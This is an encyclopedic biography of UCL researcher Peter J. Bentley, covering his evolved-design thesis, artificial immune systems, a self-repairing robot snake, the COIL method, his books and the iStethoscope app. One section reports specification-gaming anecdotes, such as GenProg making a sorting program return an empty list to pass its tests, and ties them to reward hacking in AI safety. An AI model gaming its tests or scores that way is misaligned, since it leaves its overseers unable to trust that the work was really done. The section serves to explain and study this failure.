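# Peter J. Bentley: evolutionary computation researcher, UCL professor and science author

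## Education, academic posts and the doctoral project on evolved designs

Peter J. Bentley (born 1972) is a British computer scientist at University College London (UCL). He works in evolutionary computation, a family of methods that solve problems by varying a population of candidate solutions, keeping the better ones and repeating. He has also written popular-science books and made a bestselling phone app. In 2017 he sat on a panel about AI at the European Parliament in Brussels. According to STOA (2017), the Parliament's body for assessing science and technology, he argued that AI lacks, and always will lack, the general intelligence to threaten humanity seriously. The Parliament followed up in March 2018 with *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), a set of four opinion pieces, including one by Bentley.

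Bentley received a BSc in computer science (artificial intelligence) from the University of Essex in 1993 and a PhD from the University of Huddersfield in 1996, when he was 24. Jonathan Wakefield, of Huddersfield's School of Engineering, supervised the doctorate and wrote several papers on it with him. By 1998 Bentley was publishing from UCL's computer science department, and he has remained affiliated with it since. He was an honorary research fellow when *Cutting edge*, his newspaper column about his research, appeared in 2002. By about 2008 he was an honorary senior research fellow, the title given in the Lifeboat Foundation's adviser profile, *Dr. Peter J. Bentley*. *Peter J Bentley*, from the publisher Penguin, lists him as honorary reader (the rank below professor) and senior college teacher. He had become an honorary professor and teaching fellow by the time the AI conference Rise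 of AI posted *Prof. Dr. Peter Bentley*, while he was chief technology officer of the company Braintree (2016 to 2019).

An honorary post at a British university is an affiliation, usually unpaid, that lets someone use an academic title, publish under the university's name and often supervise students while earning a living elsewhere. It is separate from an honorary degree. Bentley seems to have both unpaid and paid roles, since two of those profiles list a teaching post alongside the honorary title, and universities usually pay for teaching.

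Sources differ on his current title at UCL. The design-software company Autodesk lists him as an honorary professor on its page *Peter Bentley*, while other current biographies call him Professor of Digital Biology, using his own term for computing modelled on natural processes. Autodesk's page includes nothing later than 2023, so a more recent change of title could explain the difference. He has also been a collaborating professor at KAIST, the South Korean science and technology university, since 2008 or earlier, and a visiting professor at Autodesk's research arm since 2020.

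### How a genetic algorithm works

In his thesis, *Generic Evolutionary Design of Solid Objects using a Genetic Algorithm*, Bentley tried to make a computer design finished shapes from scratch. "Generic" meant that one program should be able to design many kinds of object. Engineers now call this approach generative design, in which software, rather than a person, produces designs from stated requirements.

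To use a genetic algorithm, a programmer first decides how to write candidate solutions as strings of "genes", often binary numbers, so that each string stands for some candidate, good or bad. The computer creates a first population of random strings, decodes each one and scores the result with a fitness function, a formula or test that measures how well a candidate does its job. It then selects parents at random, favouring those with better scores. It combines each pair by copying some genes from one parent and the rest from the other (crossover), and mutates the child by flipping an occasional bit. The computer scores the children in the same way and repeats the process, typically for hundreds of generations.

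Suppose one parent codes for a table with a good top and a bad base, and the other for the reverse. A child can inherit the good half of each. It is equally likely to inherit both bad halves, but then it scores poorly and leaves few descendants. Mutation adds values that neither parent had. The loop itself contains no knowledge of furniture, so the results depend on the code and the fitness function, and much of the doctoral work went into those two.

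### Solid shapes as strings of numbers

Bentley's program, GADES (Genetic Algorithm Designer), built every object out of rectangular blocks. Bentley and Wakefield describe the scheme in *Generic evolutionary design* (1998). Each block has nine genes. Three give its width, height and depth, three give its position, and three define a flat cut that can slice a piece off it, so that a few blocks can approximate a curved surface. Each gene has sixteen bits, so a five-block object takes 720 bits, which allows more than 10^216 different strings, too many to check one by one.

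The number of blocks could also evolve. Mutations, with a default probability of one in a hundred, split a block in two or deleted one. Parents could therefore have strings of different lengths, and splicing those at arbitrary points can put one block's height where another's position belongs. The two researchers therefore wrote a crossover routine that first finds matching points in the two strings and exchanges genes only there.

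Overlapping blocks caused more trouble. In *The Table* (1995), a paper on an early prototype, Bentley and Wakefield report that the obvious remedies failed. Discarding every design with an overlap wasted much of the computer's time because so many offspring had one. Rewriting the genes so that the blocks merely touched was worse, because many children differed from their parents only in the overlap and the repair turned them back into copies. Bentley and Wakefield solved the problem by leaving the genes alone and squashing the blocks only when the genes were decoded into a shape.

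The finished version of GADES kept a main population of 200 designs and bred 160 new ones each generation, which replaced the weakest. It also gave each design a fixed lifespan, so that a poor design with one lucky score from an unreliable test could not keep breeding indefinitely. Most objects took around 500 generations to evolve, which meant scoring about 80,000 designs per run.

### Scoring several aims at once

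A table has to satisfy several demands together, and they pull against each other. A large, solid top adds weight. The usual way out is to add up the separate scores, but the scores come in different units and ranges, and the one with the biggest numbers swamps the rest. Bentley and Wakefield compared six remedies in *Finding Acceptable Solutions in the Pareto-Optimal Range using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithms*. For GADES they chose a method that first puts every score on a common scale, using the lowest and highest values found for that aim:

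scaled score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

The program multiplies each scaled score by a weight for importance and adds the results. Scores here measure faults, so the lowest total wins.

To illustrate the scaling, suppose two candidate tables should each have the right mass and a top at the right height. Mass errors have so far ranged from 0 to 20 kilograms, and height errors from 0 to 200 millimetres.

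| | Mass error | Height error | Plain sum | Scaled sum | Scaled sum, height counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 10 kg | 20 mm | 30 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Table B | 2 kg | 80 mm | 82 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 |

Table A wins on the plain sum only because measurements in millimetres are large numbers. In centimetres, the sums would be 12 and 10, and table B would win. Table B wins on the scaled sum whatever the unit. Doubling the importance of height puts A ahead again, this time because somebody decided what matters in a table.

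The researchers found the same effect in their own tests on a standard mathematical problem with two aims, whose balanced answer is 1.0. They divided one aim's scores by a thousand and ran each method 2,000 times. Plain summing gave an average answer of 2.01, because the shrunken aim had in effect no influence, while the scaled method gave 0.99. When they instead doubled the importance of one aim, which moves the balanced answer to 1.33, the scaled method gave 1.31.

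### The evolved table

Bentley wrote in his 2002 column that he was known for his evolved coffee table. He had used the table as a test object from early on, and the 1995 experiments included failures.

The prototype used blocks without the slanting cut, a fixed number of them per run, and a population of 100. The first fitness function had five criteria: the table should be the right size, have the right mass, form a single piece, stand under its own weight and have a flat top at the right height. With five blocks and 300 generations, most runs produced compromises, such as a table with a good top but too much mass, or one with the right mass but a top on several levels. These tables stood up, but most would have toppled with an object on top. So the researchers added a sixth criterion, that the table stay upright with an object at its very edge. Tables in the next runs met it with either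 a very low centre of mass or a very wide base.

Using either fewer or more blocks made the designs worse. With three blocks, the researchers expected a simple stack of base, column and top, but this seldom appeared because random starting positions rarely put three blocks above one another. Most of the resulting tables were unstable. With ten blocks, the designs had useless lumps, and one improved considerably when the researchers removed its spare blocks by hand.

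Nearly all of these tables stood on a single support. Four-legged tables appeared only after Bentley and Wakefield imposed symmetry by having the program evolve a quarter of the object and mirror it twice. Even then, some runs produced one large central base. Many of the results looked cluttered, which is unsurprising because the fitness function did not assess appearance.

### What the designer still had to supply

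By the 1998 chapter, the system had been applied to fifteen design tasks, including tables, steps, heatsinks for computer chips, seven kinds of optical prism, train fronts, boat hulls, a saloon car and a sports car. Bentley and Wakefield reported that it produced designs people judged acceptable for all fifteen. They concluded that a genetic algorithm could evolve designs from scratch "without any human intervention".

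That is a fair description of the loop while it runs, but it is too strong for the project as a whole, because somebody had to choose the tests and set the target values for every new object. A library of reusable tests, such as mass, stability and surface area, shortened this work. The saloon car evolved around a fixed chassis, and the researchers added wheels to the pictures of both cars. The run for the porro prism started from right-angle prisms that the system had evolved earlier.

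Evolving a penta-prism also required help, of a more specific kind. This prism reflects light twice, turning an image through 90 degrees while keeping it upright. Bentley explains in *Aspects of Evolutionary Design by Computers* (1998) that a design with only the first reflection is worse than one with none, because that reflection sends the light almost opposite to where it should go. The runs therefore settled on a simpler prism with a single reflection, which sent the light in the right direction but turned the image upside down. They moved away from it only when a penalty was added for exactly that design, which required someone to know already what was wrong with it.

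The quality of the results also depends on how closely the tests match real conditions. GADES scored heatsinks on surface area and produced jagged, intricate surfaces, but a deep crevice adds area without necessarily shedding much heat. For cars and hulls, the program roughly approximated air and water flow by firing simulated particles at the shape and adding up the forces of the collisions. The sloping windscreens and the sports car's rear spoiler evolved to do well in that simulation. In 2002 Bentley wrote that evolution in his computer "was better at designing than me". The 1998 chapter does not compare the program with a human designer on the same tasks, so this is best read as a remark about his own drawing.

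### How new the work was

Bentley wrote in a 1998 review that people had been using evolutionary computation to generate designs, in one form or another, for ten to fifteen years. This makes it hard to accept without qualification the claim in biographies of him that his doctoral thesis pioneered the use of evolutionary computation for generative design.

Much of that earlier work improved existing designs. The 1998 chapter cites a case in which an engineer typically needed eight weeks to optimise a jet-engine turbine, while a genetic algorithm took two days and achieved three times the improvement. A system called Engineous had handled more than twenty such tasks by 1992. All these programs needed an existing design to start from. TRADES, a 1993 program for mechanical transmissions, did produce new arrangements, but from ready-made parts such as worm gears and belt drives. The biologist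 Richard Dawkins in the 1980s, and Stephen Todd and the artist William Latham by 1992, had evolved free forms on a computer, with a person choosing the parents by eye in each generation. Bentley and Wakefield claimed that their advance was to combine this freedom of form with automatic scoring for function.

Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, is an awkward case because his method was close to Bentley's. In 1994 he evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of blocks, scored automatically on how well they swam or walked. Like Bentley, he started from random forms and kept human taste out of the scoring. The 1998 chapter omits him from its survey of earlier work. Bentley's review of the same year includes him, but under artificial life rather than design. That classification is partly justified, because Sims wanted to evolve behaviour in a simulated world and had no interest in furniture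 or boat hulls.

The thesis made a real contribution, though a narrower one than the biographies suggest. It presented a single program that, given a new set of tests, could turn random blocks into a usable shape for a table, a prism or a hull. In 1995 the two researchers had worded their claim carefully, writing that "very few, if any" systems could yet evolve a design from scratch with no human input along the way.

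## Digital biology research at UCL and its use in industrial design

After joining UCL, Bentley extended his research from evolution to other natural processes, including immune defence, insect swarms and embryo growth. Digital biology covers both computing that borrows from nature and computer models that help biologists. In *Why Biologists and Computer Scientists Should Work Together*, Bentley (2001) used the term "digital biologist" for people from either field who have come to value both.

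Bentley argued that computer scientists and biologists ignore years of expertise in each other's fields. Computer scientists who borrow from nature mostly read other computer scientists, and biologists who need a simulation tend to write it themselves. Collaboration is slow at first because the two sides use different vocabularies and run experiments differently, but he thought these differences led to more original research than either side could produce alone. He sorted the projects by which field benefits. Some serve mainly biology, some serve mainly computing, and some run two related strands side by side. The rarest are single projects that serve both fields equally.

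Bentley developed PLANTWORLD, a simulation of evolving plants, with the ecologist Jacqui Dyer. The usual equations predict more extinctions in places prone to disasters such as fires, and Dyer thought they did not account for evidence that ecosystems adapt to such events. The program could handle 400,000 plants and used real rainfall data. It had no fitness function, and a plant that found enough water grew and set seed. Each plant's genes determined traits such as the months in which it lay dormant. Tiny, short-lived "grasses" and large "trees" that could reach the water table evolved and lived side by side.

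In a computing project, Bentley and Tim Blackwell treated musical notes as points in a space of pitch, loudness and start time, and had a simulated swarm follow the notes of a live singer or saxophonist. They found that a rule against collisions, which standard swarm-based search methods leave out, stopped the swarm from swinging back and forth around its target.

These examples all come from Bentley's own department, and he did not compare them with similar projects done without a biologist, so his argument is more a recommendation based on experience than a research finding.

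He also believed that books could bring the fields together, and wrote that several UCL collaborations began after one scientist read another's popular-science book. He said edited academic collections had a similar effect. Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Peter J Bentley* lists three that he edited or co-edited: *Evolutionary Design by Computers* (1999), *Creative Evolutionary Systems* (2002, with David Corne) and *On Growth, Form and Computers* (2003, with Sanjeev Kumar). Bentley and Kumar, then a doctoral student, studied how a design might grow from its genes, as an embryo does, instead of having one gene for each feature.

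Bentley had high hopes for the programme, writing in his 2002 column that "truly intelligent computers using digital biology are nearly a reality". This is hard to reconcile with the view of AI he gave in Brussels fifteen years later.

### An immune system for computer networks

The body makes antibodies by combining gene fragments partly at random, so some of them would attack its own cells. It destroys those before they can do harm, a process called negative selection. In the 1990s the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues turned this into an algorithm that generates random detectors, deletes every one that matches normal activity, and treats anything that sets off a remaining detector as suspicious. The approach is attractive for catching hackers because nobody has to describe the attacks in advance.

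In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, Bentley and his doctoral student Jungwon Kim tested whether the negative selection algorithm could cope with real network traffic. They used a public data set with 15 to 20 minutes of normal traffic and four simulated attacks, and described each connection by 33 fields, such as its duration and number of packets. A detector specified a value or range for each field. It matched a connection if enough neighbouring fields agreed, and the researchers had to decide how many were enough.

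The number of fields required for a match was critical. If a few fields are enough, each detector covers much of the possible traffic, but it almost always matches something normal and must be discarded. With a threshold of four, the program failed to produce a single valid detector in a day, although the standard formula predicted 535 from 955 attempts. With a threshold of nine, it needed fewer than three attempts and about 72 seconds per detector, but each one covered only a tiny fraction of the possible traffic.

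Kim and Bentley ran the second version on one class of connection, with 154 normal examples for filtering and 38 held back for testing. A set of 1,000 detectors took about 20 hours to generate. On average, the detectors caught 14% to 16% of the connections in the four attack sets and 2.3% of a fifth set made of random strings. They also flagged 12.6% of the held-back normal connections, so an alarm was almost no evidence that a connection was hostile.

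The formula for the number of detectors has two parts:

chance of a match ≈ m⁻ʳ × [(l − r)(m − 1) ÷ m + 1]

detectors needed = −ln(share of intrusions missed) ÷ chance of a match

Here l is the number of fields, m is the number of values each gene can take, and r is the threshold. When m is 10, raising the threshold by one field cuts the chance of a match roughly tenfold. Kim and Bentley calculated that catching 80% of intrusions would need 643,775,165 detectors, which would take their computer about 1,429 years. The formula as printed, with 33 fields, ten values and a threshold of nine, gives about 71 million detectors and about 160 years, so their figure may be wrong, though both numbers are far from practical.

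More detectors might not have been enough. The researchers suspected that the normal and hostile samples contained overlapping patterns. If so, no number of detectors could fully separate them.

An earlier system by Steven Hofmeyr and Forrest had given promising results, but it described a connection only by its source, destination and port (the numbered channel for a service such as email). Kim and Bentley objected that such a short description cannot reveal abuse inside an otherwise normal connection. Their own fuller description could in principle reveal it, but made the search for detectors unmanageable.

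Kim and Bentley concluded that negative selection should only filter out bad detectors, and that another process should produce good ones. For that process they again borrowed from the immune system. When an antibody works, the immune system clones the cells that make it, with small mutations, and so improves its response. The software version tests small groups of detectors against an example of an attack, raises the fitness of the best detector in each group, and makes mutated copies of the fittest. In *Towards an artificial immune system for network intrusion detection* (2001), they tested this combination on three data sets from a public machine-learning repository, an easier test than the live traffic that motivated the project.

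The immunobiologist Robin Callard helped Bentley and Kim understand the biology and judge which theories of it to trust. Bentley attributed their failure to copying a single immune process in isolation, which supports one part of his case for collaboration. In *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008), Kim, Bentley and colleagues still found the approach appealing, partly because the human immune system protects the body without central control.

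### A robot snake that recovers from damage

Siavash Haroun Mahdavi wrote a master's dissertation at UCL in 2002 on evolving motion, and he and Bentley built a robot snake. Its muscles were wires made of nitinol, a nickel-titanium alloy that contracts when an electric current passes through it and returns to its original shape when the current stops. A genetic algorithm searched for the order in which to activate the wires. Each candidate was a string of binary digits corresponding to the wires, and the sequences that moved the snake most efficiently produced the most offspring.

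Mahdavi and Bentley (2003) reported that the best sequence made the snake undulate like a cobra until one of its four wires accidentally snapped. The algorithm then evolved a different sequence, closer to the movement of an earthworm. In a second set of experiments, Mahdavi and Bentley damaged muscles on purpose, and they reported in *An Evolutionary Approach to Damage Recovery of Robot Motion with Muscles* (2003) that evolution again found sequences that restored movement.

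The method works without diagnosing the fault. When a wire breaks, any sequence that relied on it scores badly, and sequences that make better use of the remaining wires outscore it. The designer does not have to list possible breakages or model the robot's body. However, candidates have to be tried on the real, damaged machine, which takes time and wears it out further. The snake also had no sensors to correct its movement as it went.

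American City & County's *Robot Spy Can Survive Battlefield Damage*, a digest of press coverage, described a modular version of the robot with three wires per segment and an antenna for sending sound and video. *Innately adaptive robotics through embodied evolution* (Mahdavi and Bentley, 2006) later extended the research from damage to unfamiliar environments.

Mahdavi and Bentley opened their paper on deliberate damage by stating that robots able to recover from damage "did not exist outside science fiction". That overstates the novelty, since engineers had long worked on fault-tolerant machines, but it was unusual to test a robot that had to learn to overcome an unexpected problem. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), a paper from another group, counts the snake among only a handful of learning systems that had faced such a test. The group's own method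 needed 25 trials and 20 minutes to get a damaged six-legged robot walking. The group compared it with three other approaches, but not with the snake's.

### Mahdavi's company and Autodesk

Mahdavi later completed a PhD under Bentley and founded Within Technologies, formerly Complex Matters. The IT History Society dates the company's founding to July 2008. It made design software for 3D printing, which can produce internal structures that are hard to make by other methods. Autodesk bought the company in 2014 and sold its technology as Autodesk Within.

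According to the trade site 3D Printing Industry, an engineer enters limits on a part's weight, stress and how far it may shift under load. The software then generates designs with an outer skin and an inner lattice of varying density. Autodesk's showcase was a light, strong roll hoop, the bar that protects a driver if a car overturns. A medical version let implant makers design coatings that help bone attach to an implant.

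Biographies of Bentley mention this history alongside his thesis, which suggests that today's generative design software can be traced back to him. Part of this link is documented. Bentley supervised Mahdavi, the two published together on evolved robot motion, and Mahdavi's company supplied the technology for an Autodesk product. Bentley's own position at Autodesk began in 2020, six years after the purchase.

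It is reasonable to infer that Bentley's design methods influenced the software, because a student of his would have known the idea of generating a shape from stated requirements. But the available evidence does not establish that Autodesk's software descends from GADES. 3D Printing Industry describes the core of Within only as an "optimization engine", and many optimisation methods are not evolutionary. The robot papers concern movement, not the shape of parts. Autodesk also had other sources for its later tools. In its announcement of Within, it described its own separate generative design project, Dreamcatcher, and planned to add such features to more of its products over time. Bentley can fairly claim to have trained the founder of a company that mattered to the industry.

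### COIL: learning where the valid designs are

In later work with Autodesk, Bentley returned to the problem of decoding genes into valid designs, which he had worked on in his thesis. For GADES, he and Wakefield had hand-written the rule for squashing overlapping blocks. In *COIL*, Bentley, Lim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a program could learn such a decoding rule.

COIL (Constrained Optimization in Latent Space) first generates thousands of examples that satisfy a constraint, regardless of how good they are otherwise. It then trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that converts each example into a set of "latent" numbers and learns to rebuild the example from them. Because the network is trained only on valid examples, nearly any setting of the latent numbers should decode into another valid one. Finally, a genetic algorithm evolves the latent numbers, decoding each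 candidate before scoring it. Its mutations are still random, but they rarely produce an invalid solution.

The researchers tested this on a simple goal, making the sum of the squares of several numbers as small as possible. With no constraint, the best answer sets every number to zero. Their first constraint required the numbers to average at least 45, so the best permitted answer sets every number to 45. If each number can range from −50 to 50, the chance that a random guess meets this constraint is one in 20 for a single number, about one in 1,800 for three numbers, and about one in 3.7 billion for ten. The second constraint required each number to exceed the one before it by between 8 and 10.

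Bentley and colleagues tried both constraints with one to ten numbers and repeated every run 100 times. An ordinary genetic algorithm with the same settings did badly. Under the first constraint, it sacrificed good scores for validity but achieved neither. Under the second, it sometimes scored well, but only by breaking the constraint. COIL's solutions satisfied the first constraint almost perfectly and the second perfectly, and scored better on the goal in every case, "often by a huge margin". Bentley and colleagues graph the gap for different problem sizes but do not give a single figure for it.

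The comparison somewhat favours COIL. Both searches used only 20 candidates and 50 generations, but COIL also had 5,000 valid examples to learn from. For the first constraint, the researchers produced these by repeatedly running a genetic algorithm with 200 candidates for up to 200 generations. For the second, they wrote a special program to generate them. They did not test COIL against specialised methods for constrained problems, and acknowledged that it might be slower. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a learned representation makes the search easier, but not that it saves work on a one-off problem.

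The saving should come when the constraint stays fixed and the goal keeps changing, as often happens in design. Once the network has learned the constraint, using it adds little time. With three numbers, 100 runs took 8.43 seconds, compared with 3.74 seconds for the ordinary algorithm.

In their two-number example, the network learned to keep the numbers about 8 apart, at the narrow end of the permitted range. That suited this goal, because a narrow gap gives the smallest sum of squares, but COIL might have done worse with a goal that favoured a gap of 10. Bentley and colleagues also warned that COIL cannot guarantee validity, so it may not suit constraints that a design must never break.

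### Programs that met the goal in the wrong way

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolved programs that surprised their makers. Bentley was one of its dozens of co-authors. The largest worry in these stories is the fitness function, because evolution improves whatever the function measures, which may differ from what the researcher wants.

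Karl Sims wanted his virtual creatures to walk, so he scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature collapse before he measured its speed.

The second case concerns GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

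Bentley's own contribution is in a different category, for legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. In it, he recalls that professional designers had told him a computer could not invent even a table, and that one of his evolved tables was later built and used for nearly two decades. He also describes dance music that he and a group of musicians evolved from 1999, scoring each track on its resemblance to number-one hits. A musician chose and combined the best eight-bar samples. The group's contract with Universal Music required them to conceal the music's source, because the company's chief executive thought nobody would buy music made by a computer.

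The table story simplifies the original experiments. It includes four-legged tables among the designs that emerged from random beginnings, but leaves out the imposed symmetry behind them. It also omits the early tables that would have toppled under a load, which exploited a loophole like those Sims encountered.

Lehman and colleagues offered their collection to AI safety researchers, who worry about systems that earn a high score by unintended means, a problem known as reward hacking. They presented the anecdotes as examples of how hard it is to foresee what an incentive will encourage, and advised researchers to look for loopholes as an adversary would. The anecdotes are good evidence that such failures occur in many kinds of system, but they cannot show how often, because the organisers selected them from 90 submissions to a call for surprising results.

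Most, but not all, of the researchers closed the loopholes once they noticed them. A group of physicists asked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and evolution put every atom in the same place. They corrected their model, got another physically impossible answer, and ended the collaboration.

The organisers made everyone who contributed a selected anecdote a co-author on the paper, and Bentley's anecdote was about furniture and dance music. We therefore can't infer from his co-authorship whether he shared the paper's concern about AI safety.

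## Popular books, broadcasting, a phone app and company work

Bentley has written six popular-science books since 2001, four of which deal with AI or artificial life. His tone on AI grew more cautious over those years, a change that began well before the Brussels debate.

### Digital Biology and the claim of life inside computers

In *Digital Biology* (2001), Bentley asked general readers to think of a computer as a "universe creator". A programmer sets the rules, and digital things can then evolve, grow or organise themselves. In a *New York Times* review, the science writer Carl Zimmer (2002) retold Bentley's example of the engineer Adrian Thompson, who evolved circuits that could distinguish high tones from low ones. Thompson did not fully understand how the circuits worked, and looked for clues in the temperature of different parts of the chip.

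Bentley closed the book with a general law: "Many things that interact with feedback and are perturbed create complexity." In a note, he conceded that such systems may also get stuck or become random. Because of that exception, a programmer can't use the law to predict whether a particular set of rules will produce anything interesting.

He also claimed that the inhabitants of these digital worlds were "every bit as biological as you". Zimmer objected that programs copy only biologists' understanding of nature, which is often crude. The most complex digital brains of the time had a few thousand simulated neurons, compared with about 100 billion in a person. These objections don't refute Bentley's principle. If rules matter more than material, a computer could in theory contain life, but someone would first have to find the right rules. Zimmer also mentioned antivirus software that worked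 well even though it was based on a 1970s model of the immune system that immunologists had since rejected.

Claudio Mattiussi, a researcher at the Swiss institute EPFL, found the book well written and essentially correct. But in his review, *Digital Biology*, he warned against "cargo-cult models", which copy the form of a natural process but miss something essential. He took the phrase from the physicist Richard Feynman's story of islanders who built imitation runways and waited for planes to land. In *We have a lot to learn from ants* (Times Higher Education, 2002), Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist who also worked at UCL, likewise rejected the claim about real biology but expected the methods to change people's lives.

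In the book, Bentley predicted that the first person to converse with an alien intelligence would be a scientist "talking to an evolved digital neural network".

### Two books without much AI

In 2008 Bentley published *The Undercover Scientist* and *The Book of Numbers*, an illustrated history of mathematics that was reissued in 2016 as *The Invention of Numbers*. According to Hachette UK, Bentley argues in the history that numbers are at the heart of the universe and have shaped fields from philosophy to computing. He numbered its chapters −1, 0, 0.000000001, 1 and so on, ending with infinity and the imaginary number i.

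The science writer Brian Clegg gave Bentley's *The Book of Numbers* (2008) three stars in a review for Pop Science Books. He liked the storytelling but thought the book only skimmed its subject. In the chapter on e, the base of natural logarithms, Bentley called it the greatest invention but never explained why.

The Finnish mathematician Matti Lehtinen was harsher. In *Kaunis kirja numeroista vai lukufloppi?* (2009), a review of the Finnish translation, he listed errors such as a metre defined as a millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator (it was a ten-millionth). Another was the claim that the Babylonians got 360 degrees by dividing a circle into 60 parts and each of those into 60, which would give 3,600. Lehtinen blamed some of the clumsiness on a translator who did not know the terminology, so some of the faults he found may not be Bentley's.

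Bentley's *The Undercover Scientist* takes the reader through a day of accidents, from a slip on a wet bathroom floor to a broken tooth, and explains the science behind each. Reviewing the book, Clegg (2008) found the story forced and much of the science too basic for adults. A reader, Diane Clarkson, replied on the same page that the accidents made the explanations memorable. Kirkus Reviews (2009) agreed with Clegg that the story was contrived, but thought Bentley was solid on modern technology such as mobile phones and glues.

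### Digitized: AI as computing's difficult adolescence

*Digitized* (2012) is a history of computer science, with chapters numbered in binary from 000 to 111. Bentley's theme is that nearly everyone depends on a science that few notice. *A short history of computer science* (2012), by the book's publisher, Oxford University Press, compares the field to a growing child. Turing and other pioneers began it, the Internet brought growth spurts, and then came a "difficult adolescent stage where the promises of AI were never achieved".

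Wilson (2013), in *Digitized*, described the chapter on AI, "Building bionic brains", as an account of how AI research rose, fell and perhaps rose again. According to New York Journal of Books' *Digitized*, Bentley began with Theseus, a maze-solving electronic mouse from 1952, and went on to programs that play games. He then turned to methods that did not depend on a computer understanding anything. Translation software compared words in context across huge amounts of online text, without determining their meaning. At MIT, Rodney Brooks gave small robots simple instincts that switched on and off as their surroundings changed. John Holland, a pioneer of genetic algorithms, started work on programs that evolve, so the recovery includes Bentley's own field.

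The part about word statistics has held up best, because today's language models also learn from patterns in vast amounts of text, though by far more powerful methods. The line about AI's unkept promises, published in March 2012, is now the most dated. That autumn a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which set off the current AI boom.

The publisher, not Bentley, wrote that line, but it agrees with the rise and fall that Wilson found in the chapter. It also contrasts with Bentley's 2002 statement that truly intelligent computers were nearly a reality. The change therefore came at least five years before he spoke in Brussels.

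Wilson recommended the book to anyone who wanted to know what computer science is about. M.A. Orthofer gave it a B in a Complete Review review titled *Digitized* (2012), praising the explanations of software and Internet protocols but complaining of biographical padding, such as a remark on Claude Shannon's piercing eyes. Orthofer was also surprised to find almost nothing about phone apps, although Bentley had made a very popular one. The New York Journal of Books reviewer regretted that Bentley had left out surveillance, censorship, jobs lost to automation and the risks of letting computers make decisions.

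### Two short introductions to AI

In the pocket-sized guide *10 Short Lessons in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020), Bentley covers the origins of the two fields, the algorithms behind them, how machines sense the world and handle language, and the harder problems of emotion and imagination.

Clegg liked this one better and gave it four stars in Pop Science Books' *Pocket Einstein* (2020). He thought Bentley had largely avoided the over-promising that had led AI into several "winters", periods when interest and funding dried up. He also welcomed the attention to robots, including what they do badly.

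Clegg's main complaint was that the explanation of neural networks was too simple to show how they work. Bentley praised image recognition without exploring why programs needed millions of examples when a child needs a handful. Large models can now often learn a new category from a few examples, but only after training on an enormous amount of other data. Clegg also wanted more on how easily such systems are fooled and how hard it is to find out why they reached a decision. Bentley knew the second problem well, having described Thompson's mysterious chip in his first book.

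On the recommendation site BookDNA, Bentley complained of "the hype that forever seems to surround AI" and called attempts to reproduce intelligence in algorithms "frequently pretty stupid". He added that he still knew nothing about intelligence, real or artificial, and doubted that anyone else did.

*Artificial Intelligence in Byte-sized Chunks* (2024) is a 224-page history told through particular programs and the scientists who made them, according to the publisher's description in Angus & Robertson's listing. It starts in 1948 with Turochamp, a set of chess-playing rules that Alan Turing and David Champernowne devised before any computer could run them, and ends with ChatGPT and Google Gemini. As in 2012, the story is one of ups and downs since the 1950s, though the second rise was then still a "perhaps". Because the description is advertising, it is evidence of what the book covers but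 not of how well Bentley explains it.

### Radio, magazines and public debates

Most of what is known about Bentley's media work comes from biographies written to introduce him. His publisher Hachette calls him a regular contributor to BBC Radio 4, and the Lifeboat Foundation lists a half-hour Radio 4 documentary, *Natural Technology*, broadcast in 2001. Robyn Williams also interviewed him about evolving robots on Australia's ABC National Radio.

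According to his Rise of AI biography, he was a contributing editor of *WIRED UK* and a regular writer for the BBC's science magazine *Focus*, now *BBC Science Focus*. He also hosted the Royal Institution's monthly Café Scientifique, an informal evening where the public can question a scientist. The same biography lists him as a finalist for a 2010 science-book prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

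On 9 July 2007 Bentley chaired a debate on complexity and evolution at London's Natural History Museum, during a major conference on evolutionary computation. The panelists were Richard Dawkins, the geneticist Steve Jones and the developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert. Bentley had urged in print that biologists and computer scientists talk to each other, and the debate was a public example of this.

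### iStethoscope: a phone microphone as a stethoscope

Bentley's best-known product, an iPhone stethoscope app, began as an advertisement for a new book. He told Laurance (2009), in *59p stethoscope on iPhone proves a hit*, that he had wanted the app to be free and to do something useful.

The user presses the end of the phone with the microphone against the chest and listens through headphones. The difficulty is separating the heartbeat, which is mostly low-pitched, from everything else. In his slides *Auscultation with the iPhone* (auscultation means listening to the body), Bentley gave the two filters that do this. Here x is the incoming sound, y is the output and t counts the samples:

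low-pass: y(t) = y(t−1) + [x(t) − y(t−1)] ÷ α

high-pass: y(t) = [y(t−1) + x(t) − x(t−1)] ÷ β

The low-pass filter moves the output only part of the way towards each new sample. If α is 10, a steady input eventually gets through at full strength, but one that flips between +1 and −1 at every sample shrinks to about a twentieth of its size. The filter therefore reduces hiss but keeps the heartbeat. The high-pass filter responds to the change from one sample to the next, so with β above 1 a constant or very slow signal dies away.

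The app also amplified the sound and kept the last eight seconds. Users could email the recording with a spectrogram, a picture of its pitches over time. Bentley dropped an automatic pulse counter because it was not accurate enough across different phones and bodies.

### Downloads and press coverage

Bentley said that several million people downloaded the app in its first six months. Not all of these were sales, because the app was free at first. He later added recording and emailing at the request of heart specialists, and by December 2009 the app cost 59p. Rise of AI calls the paid version, iStethoscope Pro, a number one bestseller but gives no sales figure. In September 2010, Mail & Guardian's *iPhone set to replace stethoscope* (2010) reported that a new free version was being downloaded more than 500 times a day. Three million downloads in six months would average over 16,000 a day,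 so either interest had fallen steeply or the earlier estimate was too high.

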